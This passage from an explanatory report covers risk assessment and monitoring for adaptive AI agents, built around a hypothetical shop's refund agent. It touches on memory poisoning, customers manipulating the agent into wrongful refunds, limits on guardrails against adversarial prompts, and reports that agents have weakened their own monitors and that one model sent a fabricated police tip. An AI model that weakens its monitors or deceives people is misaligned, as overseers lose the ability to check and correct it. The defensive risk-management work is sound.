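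The FAIR Institute promotes FAIR, a rival method that estimates risk in frequencies and money, so it has an interest in finding fault with NIST's table. But it rightly argues that the table is flawed unless "moderate" means something different in each column, even though NIST states that the scores aren't probabilities. However, NIST doesn't require the table, so an organisation can substitute its own rule.

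The proposed repair multiplies the ends of the two score ranges, takes the midpoint and finds the band it belongs to. This works for a single attempt but can understate the likelihood of harm from repeated ones. If there are ten attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of harm, an attack is almost certain to start, and the chance of harm per attempt is rated very low. Multiplying the ranges gives a midpoint of 2, which is very low, although the chance of at least one harmful attempt in the year is 18%. NIST's table gives low, which is closer. But it would also give low for a hundred such attempts, when the yearly chance of harm is over 86%, because further attempts can't raise the rating once an attack is almost certain to start. NIST allows assessors to take the estimated frequency into account in such cases, and they should do so for an agent that anyone can message at any time.

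Wide bands also hide changes. With ten attempts a year, an increase in the chance of harm from 2% to 2.4% per attempt raises the yearly chance from 18% to 22%, which moves it from low to moderate. A further increase to 14% per attempt raises the yearly chance to 78%, which is still moderate. A manager who saw only the bands would react to the first increase, which is trivial, and miss the serious one that followed.

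The table can even rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose the shop counts any loss between £2,000 and £20,000 as moderate. A poisoned model has a 20% chance of costing £18,000, an expected loss of £3,600. A leaked discount code has a 25% chance of costing £3,000, an expected loss of £750. The poisoned model has a low likelihood and a moderate impact, so its risk is low. The leaked code has a moderate likelihood and a moderate impact, so its risk is moderate and it ranks higher.

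NIST acknowledges that having few categories makes risks hard to compare, and that experts may rate the same risk very differently unless the categories are clearly defined. For a conventional system that changes once a year, the damage is limited to one bad ranking. An adaptive system needs comparisons between versions, which is where the categories work worst. The organization should record the estimated likelihood, as a percentage, and the estimated loss beside each category, so that next month's assessor can see changes within a category.

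### When a model changes its own data

The new memory in the example was added on a known date. The effects of monthly fine-tuning are harder to assess, because the agent's answers shape the rated conversations that train the next version. To estimate a risk's likelihood over the next year, the assessors would need to know how this feedback loop will change the agent.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the resulting data, the new model leads to different interest rates, and the data change again.

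Let θ stand for the model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results from putting that model into use. The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how badly the model does on an example *z*. Each round of retraining picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over *z* drawn from *D*(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining on its own data gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

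ε < γ / β

The symbols have these meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters move by some distance, the distribution of data moves by at most ε times that distance. (The distance between two distributions is how far, on average, one would have to shift the data to turn one into the other.)
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.
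- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning its minimum curvature. With a large γ, the loss rises steeply on every side of the best model, so a small shift in the data can't move the best model far.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gives the condition as εβ/γ < 1. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, repeated retraining shrinks the distance towards zero, so all starting models converge to the same model.

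One of the 2020 paper's examples is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Each retraining replaces the model's prediction θ with μ + εθ, where μ is the part of the bias that the prediction doesn't affect and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the rest. If μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.25, a model that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.25, then 0.2625, then about 0.2656, and approaches 0.2667. Each step is a quarter of the one before. An assessor who knew this could calculate from the first step of 0.05 that all later steps together would add no more than about 0.017. A likelihood estimate with a small allowance for this remaining movement could then last for years.

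### What it means if the condition fails

If the condition fails, retraining may still settle but is no longer guaranteed to. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that there is no guarantee if the loss isn't smooth or strongly convex, or if the data are too sensitive to changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues constructed examples of each failure in which retraining never settles.

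Their simplest example of endless change translates easily to fraud. A model trained on a month with a lot of fraud becomes strict, and the fraudsters go elsewhere. The next month's data contain no fraud, so retraining makes the model lenient, and the fraudsters come back. An assessor who measures losses in a strict month finds almost none and may approve the system for a year, even though it will be lenient for half of that time. The best available policy in the example is to stay constantly between strict and lenient, but retraining never reaches it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also gives a problem that has a best model but no stable one.

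The shop can't check the condition for its agent. The loss of a large language model is not strongly convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't apply even if customers hardly react to the model. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. Fraudsters who learn from their failures break that assumption, so a model that was safe in March may face better attacks in September.

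The shop can compare test results from successive versions. If the differences shrink from month to month, the loop may be settling, and the assessors have some reason to keep an estimate for longer. If the differences grow or swing back and forth, they should treat each estimate as valid for only one version.

A model can be stable, meaning that retraining no longer changes it, and still be unsafe. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes problems in which retraining converges to the model with the highest average loss on the data it produces. The shop's biased ratings, which doubled the odds of a wrongful refund each month, show how this could happen. If nobody intervened, the model would become stable only when practically every conversation ended in a wrongful refund, which would bankrupt the shop.

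### Models that put numbers on AI risk

Several research groups have tried to estimate AI risk numerically instead of in bands, but they have little history to work from. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early estimates must rely heavily on expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses this method for power plants. The paper adds that building a risk model is useful in itself because it can show which step of an attack is hardest without AI, and would therefore matter most if AI made it easier.

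*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a fuller procedure. The modellers divide a field such as cyber attacks into scenarios and build a risk model for each that combines four risk factors. Experts estimate the values through a modified Delphi process, in which they typically see the group's answers and then revise their own. The modellers then link the risk to measurable indicators, such as an AI model's score on a test.

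*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach to criminals who use AI. It starts with the risk without AI, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It then adjusts the factors according to how well AI models do on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of security tasks. It combines the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others, and uses repeated random sampling to estimate a range of possible harm. The output includes the proportional increase in expected harm from AI, the attack stages where AI helps attackers most, and the factors that contribute most to the uncertainty.

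The researchers collected estimates from both human experts and language models and compared them. If the two sets agreed, the method would be easier to repeat, but the agreement wouldn't show that either set was accurate. Testing accuracy would require comparing the predicted harm with the harm that later occurred, and data on cybercrime losses are patchy.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes work at an earlier stage. Its illustrative network for phishing connects an AI model's command of language and a company's email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious message. The paper calls for more research on how to build and test such networks systematically.

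All of these deal with attackers who use AI rather than attacks on a shop's agent, but the link between test scores and risk would still be useful to the shop. Experts could agree once on how the share of successful simulated attacks relates to the chance of real harm, and the shop could then update its estimate from each month's test result without interviewing them again. The link will weaken over time as attackers stop resembling the simulated ones, so the experts would have to revise it occasionally.

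In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) start from past failures instead of experts' forecasts. They sorted more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. To score a system, they multiply likelihood by impact, give severe outcomes extra weight, and then adjust for where the system operates, how well its owner governs it, its technical exposure and the risk left after controls. Finally, they use simulation to show how far the score could move. They object, with some justification, that most risk models give AI systems fixed scores, so engineers cannot tell whether retraining has reduced the risk.

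Incident records, though, are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it will, because they count reported failures but not the systems that ran without one. Forty reports about customer-service agents would imply a much higher rate of reported failures if a thousand shops used such agents than if a million did.

### Inferring a hidden risk state

Banerjee and Raju's CENTRY model continually re-estimates risk by treating it as a hidden state and inferring it from how the system behaves.

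Suppose the shop's agent is either sound, with a 2% chance of harm per attempt, or weakened, with an 8% chance. Before testing, the assessors think there is a 10% chance that it is weakened. They then simulate 50 attacks, and 3 succeed. This result is about 3.3 times as likely if the agent is weakened, so by Bayes' rule the probability that it is weakened rises from 10% to 27%. At ten attempts a year, the chance of at least one harmful attempt in a year becomes about 28%. This is the average of 18% for a sound agent and 55% for a weakened one, weighted by the probability of each state.

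CENTRY does something similar with many more variables. Its inputs are a stream of interactions between the AI system and its surroundings, and initial ratings for the system's data sets, hardware and models. Its hidden state has one part that changes quickly and follows the ordinary course of the interactions, and slower parts that represent the risk from each of the three components. The program predicts the next interactions, measures the error, works out which component risks might explain it, and updates itself. It can then restrict the use of a component that appears risky.

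This design suits an adaptive system better than a yearly score does, because it treats change as normal and distinguishes a brief anomaly from a lasting shift. It doesn't need someone to label each interaction as safe or harmful, though records of known causes can improve it.

The results so far are mathematical. Banerjee and Raju prove guarantees, such as staying within a risk budget and limiting the rate of false alarms, each under stated assumptions, and give an illustrative example. These results do not yet show that the estimates match the harm a real system does over a year.

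The starting ratings may also strongly affect the result. In the small example, assessors who began with a 50% chance that the agent was weakened would have ended at 77% after the same test, instead of 27%. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone can't always identify which component is responsible. They describe the division into three components as a first approximation and note that others, such as external tools and human oversight, could be added. Including tools would be essential for the shop's agent, because they determine how much money a mistake can cost.

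### Ranges instead of single values

NIST suggests that assessors can show uncertainty by reporting a range instead of a single value. For an adaptive system, a range can also stay correct after the system changes. Suppose the shop's assessors don't know whether or when the agent will get its new memory, but testing gives them good reason to think that the chance of harm per attempt will stay between 2% and 8%. At ten attempts a year, the chance of at least one harmful attempt is then between 18% and 57%. This range would still be correct in December, whereas the single figure of 18% would have been wrong by April.

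A range is often precise enough for a decision. If each successful poisoning costs £5,000, the expected yearly loss is between £1,000 and £4,000. On these figures, a safeguard that prevents the attacks is worth buying at £800 a year but not at £6,000, wherever the loss falls in that range. The shop needs a better estimate only if the safeguard costs between £1,000 and £4,000 a year, and it can then judge whether more testing is worth the money.

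The limits of the range have to come from evidence. A range of "between 1% and 90%" would remain correct after almost any change to the agent, but it is too wide to be useful. The assessors could start from the best and worst test results across recent versions, add a margin for attacks they haven't simulated, and state what would invalidate the range, such as a version in which more than 8% of simulated attempts succeed. They should also avoid assuming that an event nobody has observed is unlikely, which NIST mentions as an option for uncertain threats, because a model version that has been in service for three weeks has had little time to fail.

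If the range is still too wide to act on, the shop can reduce the possible loss instead of trying to predict it. It could require an employee to approve every refund to a customer whose account is less than three months old. That would limit what a fraudster with many new accounts could take, whether the chance of success was 2% or 8%.

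## How long does a decision to accept the risk remain valid?

In risk evaluation, the shop's assessors compare their estimate with the risk criteria. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the risk. If the limit is £3,000 of wrongful refunds a month, an estimate of £2,000 is acceptable and an estimate of £4,000 isn't. If the estimate is a range that includes the limit, the owner can accept the risk for a few weeks and then review it.

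The comparison is as easy for an adaptive system as for any other, but the acceptance is harder to rely on. The head of customer service accepts the risk of the version her assessors examined, and a different version will be answering customers next month.

### What the risk owner agrees to

ISO/IEC defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". The head of customer service can't be well informed about a version that doesn't exist yet, and the risk of release 5 may not be the particular risk she accepted for release 4. ISO/IEC subjects accepted risks to monitoring and review, but its definitions don't specify how long an acceptance should last.

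In US federal agencies, a senior official makes this decision for a whole system by granting an authorisation to operate. Under NIST SP 800-37 Revision 2 (2018), the official reviews the system's security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports and the plan for fixing known weaknesses. The official then accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf, often with conditions and an end date. If the agency monitors the system well enough, the official can replace the end date with ongoing authorisation, which means deciding again at agreed intervals and after certain events.

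Ongoing authorisation suits the agent better than one-time authorisation. But if the official reviews the risk quarterly, the agent will still get new versions between reviews, and someone has to decide in advance whether those versions may run.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same problem with medical devices that use AI. As *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out, an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. Normally, a manufacturer has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has also let manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan", which the FDA reviews together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes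 without a new application.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

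The FDA's current edition, from August 2025, keeps this structure. It also includes a flowchart for deciding whether a modification still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The 2024 text asks for a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. For example, a manufacturer might retrain the model on new data from the same kind of patients, let it accept images from another make of scanner, or add an input such as the patient's age. The manufacturer also has to state how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that manufacturers limit what the automatic updates can change.

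The manufacturer sets the pass mark before it trains the new version. If the version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The manufacturer may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. The manufacturer can't easily loosen the plan later, because changing it usually requires a new submission.

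Of the 168 AI devices that FDA cleared or approved in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one of these plans, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. The figure doesn't show whether the plans work well, and some manufacturers without one may not have intended to change their devices. FDA has also proposed the plans for medical devices in general, in its draft guidance *Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

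### A device that changed under its plan

Fibresolve is a program that examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised version 1, which used only the scan, in 2024. The maker, IMVARIA, then developed version 2 under the device's change plan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung-capacity measurement is missing, the program uses version 1 instead.

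Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. None of these patients' scans had gone into training. The plan required version 2 to meet the same minimum standards as version 1, and to be no more than ten percentage points worse on either of two measures:

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
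|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without the disease whom it correctly cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because even the lower ends of the intervals were well above −10. The improvement could be due to chance, since version 2 identified only three more of the 83 patients. The test didn't require the manufacturer to correct old weaknesses. For example, among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions found only 11.8% of those with the disease. The researchers include IMVARIA staff, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

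The shop could copy this design, but its agent is harder to test. Fibresolve gives one of two answers, and doctors can eventually establish which was right, whereas the agent can write anything. A change plan can specify exactly how the shop will fine-tune the agent, but not everything the agent might do afterwards. GPT-4o, for example, gave bad answers to questions unrelated to code after it was trained on insecure code. How far the shop can rely on its approval therefore depends on the range of behaviour it tests.

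### Deciding which changes end an approval

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to check that the system meets the Act's requirements before placing it on the market. The provider must repeat this check, called a conformity assessment, after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

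The Act exempts certain changes to systems that keep learning. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. This works much like an FDA change plan, except that for many high-risk systems the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body approves the planned changes.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use, and retrains it every month. If the company documented the retraining and its expected effects beforehand, it can continue without a new conformity assessment. If it starts selling the same software for choosing which employees to dismiss, the intended purpose has changed and the original assessment no longer covers it. The rule is less clear when a retrained version behaves in a way the company didn't document.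 To find out whether the change affects compliance, the company has to test the new version against the requirements, which is much of the work of a new assessment.

A provider must still manage a system's risks after a change that isn't substantial. Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life, with regular review and updating, and the provider has to judge the residual risk acceptable. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022), which analyses the European Commission's 2021 proposal, describes the article as a backup. A system can meet all the other requirements and still pose risks, and Article 9 requires the provider to find and reduce them. A provider may therefore have to revisit its decision to accept the risk even when the change doesn't require a new conformity assessment.

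The EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. The National Law Review reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the law wouldn't treat a fine-tuned version as a new system that needs a new conformity assessment. The shop can still borrow the distinction with little effort by writing down what the agent is for and treating the approval as ended if the agent is used for anything else.

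### Expiry dates and triggers

Companies that develop the most capable AI models have tried setting thresholds for reassessment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. A model could meet this definition through a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method, or through six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other techniques for getting more out of a model. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised their policies, so these early thresholds are not their current rules.

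The time-based thresholds are more useful for the shop. Its fine-tuning uses very little computing power compared with training the original model, so a fourfold increase in computing power would never occur, however much the agent's behaviour changed. Triggers for a refund agent should be events that can raise the loss, such as a new permission, a different supplier model or a month with unusually high refunds.

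A trigger works only if someone notices the event and understands it, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion show. The shop is in a weaker position with its supplier's model, because the shop may learn of a change weeks after the supplier does.

An acceptance that expires on 31 August will be reviewed even if nobody notices a change, but the date won't prompt a review when a dangerous change happens on 2 March. The shop therefore needs both triggers and an expiry date. If the meeting to renew the acceptance slips by a month, the agent's automatic refunds should stop by default on 31 August rather than continue until the meeting.

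### How permitted changes add up

Suppose the agent handles 97% of the shop's test conversations correctly in March, and the shop releases any version that scores no more than one point below the previous one. After twelve releases that each lose one point, the score is 85%. Every release has passed, although the same rule would have blocked a single release that lost twelve points.

The shop might not detect the individual falls. If it tests each version on 500 newly chosen conversations, chance alone can move the score by about two points in either direction. A comparison between September's version and March's would show a loss of about six points, which is much too large to be chance. Comparing each version with the one the owner approved is therefore stricter and more reliable than comparing it with last month's.

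The FDA recommends comparing each changed device with both the original and the latest version. The impact assessment must also describe how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Such an assessment could reveal dangerous combinations, such as a false address in the agent's memory and a new tool for redirecting parcels. The FDA doesn't intend to review planned changes again when the manufacturer later submits another application, though it asks for a summary of them.

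US law also stops changes from accumulating across products without review. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the version from before the planned changes. Otherwise, a second manufacturer could use the first one's altered device for comparison and then alter its own, which a third could use in turn. The altered device can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

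Anthropic's 2024 threshold similarly guarded against the accumulation of small changes, because it applied to the total increase since the last model that had received a comprehensive assessment. If each new model used 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the fourth would exceed the fourfold threshold and trigger an assessment, since 1.5⁴ is about 5.1.

However, keeping a fixed starting point means that the test goes out of date. By the following year, the March test conversations will contain old products and policies, and a version that has correctly learned the new returns period will lose marks for it. The shop has to correct such questions and rerun the March version on the corrected set, so that it compares both versions on the same questions.

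### Safeguards and future attacks

A decision to accept a risk can also go out of date when the system hasn't changed, because attackers keep looking for ways past its safeguards. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are the rules, filters and other checks meant to stop an AI system from doing what its operator forbids. The proof, by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May.

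Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, an earlier manuscript, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which establishes that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. Let *C*(*T*, *p*) be a checker that returns 1 only if *T* is true and *p* is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The theorem is that for any such checker, there is a true statement *T* for which

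*C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every *p*

The argument goes as follows:

1. An operator's policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Only finitely many programs have a length of *n* bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many blocked prompts, it is therefore true that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than *n* bits.
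3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found one that worked, and output that prompt.
4. The search program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store the number *n*, plus a fixed amount for its instructions. If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
5. A short program would then output a prompt that no short program can output, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore can't verify the statement for any prompt, although it is true for infinitely many.

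This argument alone doesn't show that some harmful prompt will always get through. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful, and the policy already blocks the prompts in question. A guardrail that refused every prompt would let no attack through, but it would make the system useless. In practice, it is hard to refuse harmful requests and still answer the others, because people can phrase either kind in endless ways.

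Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a large enough table could in principle hold the right decision for each, but he points out that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test them all. This is a strong practical objection to calling a filter complete, even if one doubts the proof. He also cites tests in which prompt attacks on agents succeeded almost every time.

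The shop's decision to accept the risk should remain valid longer if it relies on the payment system's refund limits than if it relies on a filter, because a new phrasing may get past the filter at any time but can't change the limits.

According to NIST, Vassilev's remedy is to have testers constantly search for new attacks, update the guardrails continuously, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make attacks cost more than they bring in, which doesn't require proving that no working attack exists. For example, a fraudster who spends £2,000 finding a new trick loses £1,000 if the shop stops him after twenty refunds of £50.

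### A change plan for the refund agent

The head of customer service could approve the following plan on 1 March, when release 4 goes into service:

| Item | What she approves |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | One fine-tune a month on rated conversations, starting each time from the supplier's original model |
| Fixed limits | Refunds only to the card used for the purchase, up to £50 an order and £5,000 a day, enforced by the payment system |
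| Forbidden changes | New tools, permissions or data sources, a different supplier model, a new kind of memory |
| Security test | No more than 12 of 400 simulated attempts to obtain a wrongful refund succeed |
| Quality test | A score no more than two points below release 4 on the same ordinary conversations |
| After a failure | The shop records it and keeps the last version that passed |
| End of the approval | 31 August, or earlier if wrongful refunds exceed £3,000 in a month or anyone makes a forbidden change |

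Starting from the supplier's original model each month prevents parameter changes from accumulating. It doesn't remove the feedback through the ratings, because customers rated conversations with the previous version. The testers reuse half of the simulated attacks so that they can compare versions, and replace the other half.

The security test can make mistakes in both directions. If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that a version passes depends on its true weakness like this:

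| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that the version passes |
|---|---|
| 2% | 94% |
| 4% | 19% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 8% | Less than 0.01% |

The head of customer service is therefore accepting more than the risk of release 4. If its weakness is 2%, ten real attempts a year, with a loss of £5,000 for each that succeeds, give an expected yearly loss of £1,000. But a version with a weakness of 4%, and so an expected yearly loss of £2,000, could well pass at some point during the six months. She should approve the plan only if she would accept an expected yearly loss of £2,000.

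Repeated attempts would also undermine the test. If every version had a weakness of 4% and the shop kept fine-tuning until one passed, the chance that at least one of five versions would pass is about 65%. The FDA requires a manufacturer to find the cause of a failure before testing again, and that rule would help here too.

The first six months might go like this:

| Month | Event | Result under the plan |
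|---|---|---|
| April | 9 simulated attacks succeed, and quality is unchanged | The shop deploys the new version |
| May | 15 attacks succeed | The shop keeps April's version |
| June | The fine-tune passes, and a developer asks for a tool that changes delivery addresses | The shop deploys the version without the tool, which needs its own assessment |
| July | 8 attacks succeed, but quality is one point below June's version and three below release 4 | The shop keeps June's version |
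| August | Replayed conversations reveal that the supplier has replaced its model | The approval ends, and employees approve all refunds until a new assessment |

In July, the shop would have accepted the new version if it had compared it only with June's. In August, the plan worked only because someone replayed the conversations. If the supplier made the change on 2 August and the shop replayed the conversations on the 28th, the agent ran without a valid approval for 26 days, and only the payment system's limits were certain to still work during that time.

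The plan also doesn't control what the agent stores in its memory. It forbids adding a new kind of memory, but the agent keeps adding notes to the existing one, and the monthly tests can't cover notes from later conversations with customers. The shop could stop the agent from writing to its memory between tests, but the agent would then forget what a customer had told it the day before. If the agent keeps writing notes, the approval depends on the shop noticing a harmful one before the agent acts on it too often.

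## Can monitoring detect a harmful change in time?

The approval for the shop's agent ends early if wrongful refunds exceed £3,000 in a month. The payment system records every refund but not whether the customer was owed it, so the shop can learn the wrongful total only by checking refunds. If the checks are slow, the shop may have replaced the model before it finds out that the model was making wrongful refunds.

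In the "maintain" step of SP 800-30, organisations monitor the most important risk factors. How soon they detect a harmful change depends on what they monitor, how large the change is, and how quickly someone can tell whether an outcome is right.

### What security monitoring misses

Security teams usually check that controls still work, look for configuration changes, and review logs from networks, computers and user accounts. This monitoring would reveal a stranger logging into the refund account. It may show nothing unusual when a customer talks the agent into a refund, because the agent uses its own account and an approved tool, and the amount is permitted.

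Participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents described the same gap. ExecutiveGov reports that monitoring of networks, individual computers and identities may miss prompt injections, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. For the shop's agent, the first two rows below are ordinary security monitoring, and the others are what an adaptive system needs as well:

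| What the shop watches | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limits and permissions | Someone has raised the £50 limit | Wrongful refunds below the limit |
| Model version, prompt and tool settings | An unapproved release | A supplier's silent update |
| Customers' messages | A new kind of request | A familiar request that now needs a different answer |
| The agent's answers | More promises of refunds | Whether the customers were owed them |
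| Memory entries | A "shop policy" that came from a customer | A harmless-looking note that does damage later |
| Tool calls | A refund without the usual look-up of the order | A wrongful refund that follows the usual steps |
| A sample of refunds, checked by employees | How many were wrongful | Wrongful refunds outside the sample |

The shop should take its record of tool calls from the payment provider, not from the agent. The TechRadar columnist recommends keeping such records out of an agent's reach because agents have sometimes weakened their own monitors. He also recommends checking an agent's account of its actions, and objects that the October 2026 incident practices omit identities and access tokens from their list of things to monitor.

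According to the same column, Anthropic said that a fabricated tip from one of its models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. If the shop's agent had gone wrong on 1 March and nobody had noticed for 72 days, it would have been fine-tuned twice more in that time.

### Drift in the inputs and drift in the right answers

The mix of requests the agent receives can change with the seasons. After Christmas, for example, many people want to return gifts that somebody else paid for. The rules for gifts haven't changed, but the agent has seen few such requests and may handle them badly.

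The correct answers can also change while customers keep asking the same questions in the same proportions, for example when the shop shortens its returns period.

The shop needs only customers' messages to detect drift in the inputs. Detecting drift in the right answers requires someone to establish the right answer in each case, which machine-learning researchers call a label. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) quotes an earlier paper that describes labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The shop's labels can be delayed because some refunds are wrongful only if the customer never sends the goods back, and the shop can't know that for two weeks.

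Input drift can also be harmless. A sale may double the number of delivery questions without affecting refunds. An alarm about inputs is therefore a reason to check more refunds, but doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

An adaptive system can also go wrong without either kind of drift, because a fine-tune or a new memory entry changes how the agent answers. Monitoring customers' messages won't reveal this, since the customers are behaving as before.

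### How three detectors work

The Population Stability Index (PSI) measures input drift. The shop sorts a reference month's messages into categories and records the share *eᵢ* in each category. It does the same for the current month, which gives shares *aᵢ*, and then calculates

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*)

Suppose the reference month had 60% of messages about deliveries, 30% about returns and 10% about orders, and the current month has 40%, 45% and 15%. The three terms of the PSI are 0.081, 0.061 and 0.020, which add up to about 0.16. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means the data are stable, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate drift and anything higher means major drift.

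The index detects large shifts well but rare events poorly. If a new kind of fraudulent request doubles from 0.5% to 1% of messages, it adds only about 0.0035 to the PSI. The shop would not notice so small an increase among the ordinary monthly variation.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better suited to rare events, but it needs labels. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954 for factory inspection. To detect a rise in wrongful refunds from 0.5% to 1%, the shop could proceed like this:

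1. Start with a total of zero.
2. Add 138 points for each checked refund that turns out to be wrongful.
3. Subtract 1 point for each checked refund that was right, but never let the total fall below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 550.

The points for each result depend on how much more or less likely it is at the higher rate than at the old one. A wrongful refund is twice as likely at 1% as at 0.5%, so it is strong evidence of a rise and adds to the total. A correct refund is very slightly less likely at 1%, so it subtracts a little. The total keeps returning to zero at the old rate, because the subtractions outweigh the additions, but it tends to climb at the higher rate.

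The third detector replays saved prompts to check whether the system itself has changed. The shop keeps several answers to each prompt from the approved version and collects several from the current one. A program measures how much the two sets of answers differ. It then shuffles all the answers into two random groups, measures again, and repeats this many times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is unlikely to explain it.

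Comparing a system's current answers with its earlier ones requires no labels, because the comparison only detects whether the answers have changed. It doesn't show whether a change is an improvement or a fault, so someone still has to read the answers that differ.

### What studies of deployed models have found

Models that nobody updates often get worse. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) trained four standard kinds of prediction model on 32 data sets from health care, transport, finance and weather, and tested them on later data. Quality declined over time in 91% of cases. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly, which a yearly review could easily miss. These were small prediction models, so the percentage doesn't carry over to language models. The usual remedy is to retrain the model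 as the world changes, but this creates a new problem because the model itself then changes.

A supplier can also change its model while customers keep using the same service. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first version of their paper, they asked both models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March model answered 97.6% correctly, and the June model answered 2.4% correctly.

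Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that all 500 numbers in the first test were prime. When they tried composite numbers, they found that the March version tended to call any number prime and the June version tended to call any number composite. The model's usual answer had changed, which is different from losing an ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later used both kinds of number and still reported a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%, so it is disputed how much ability the model lost. The change in its usual answer would still have mattered to a business that relied on it. The shop can avoid the flaw in the first test by including both customers who are owed a refund and customers who aren't in its own test.

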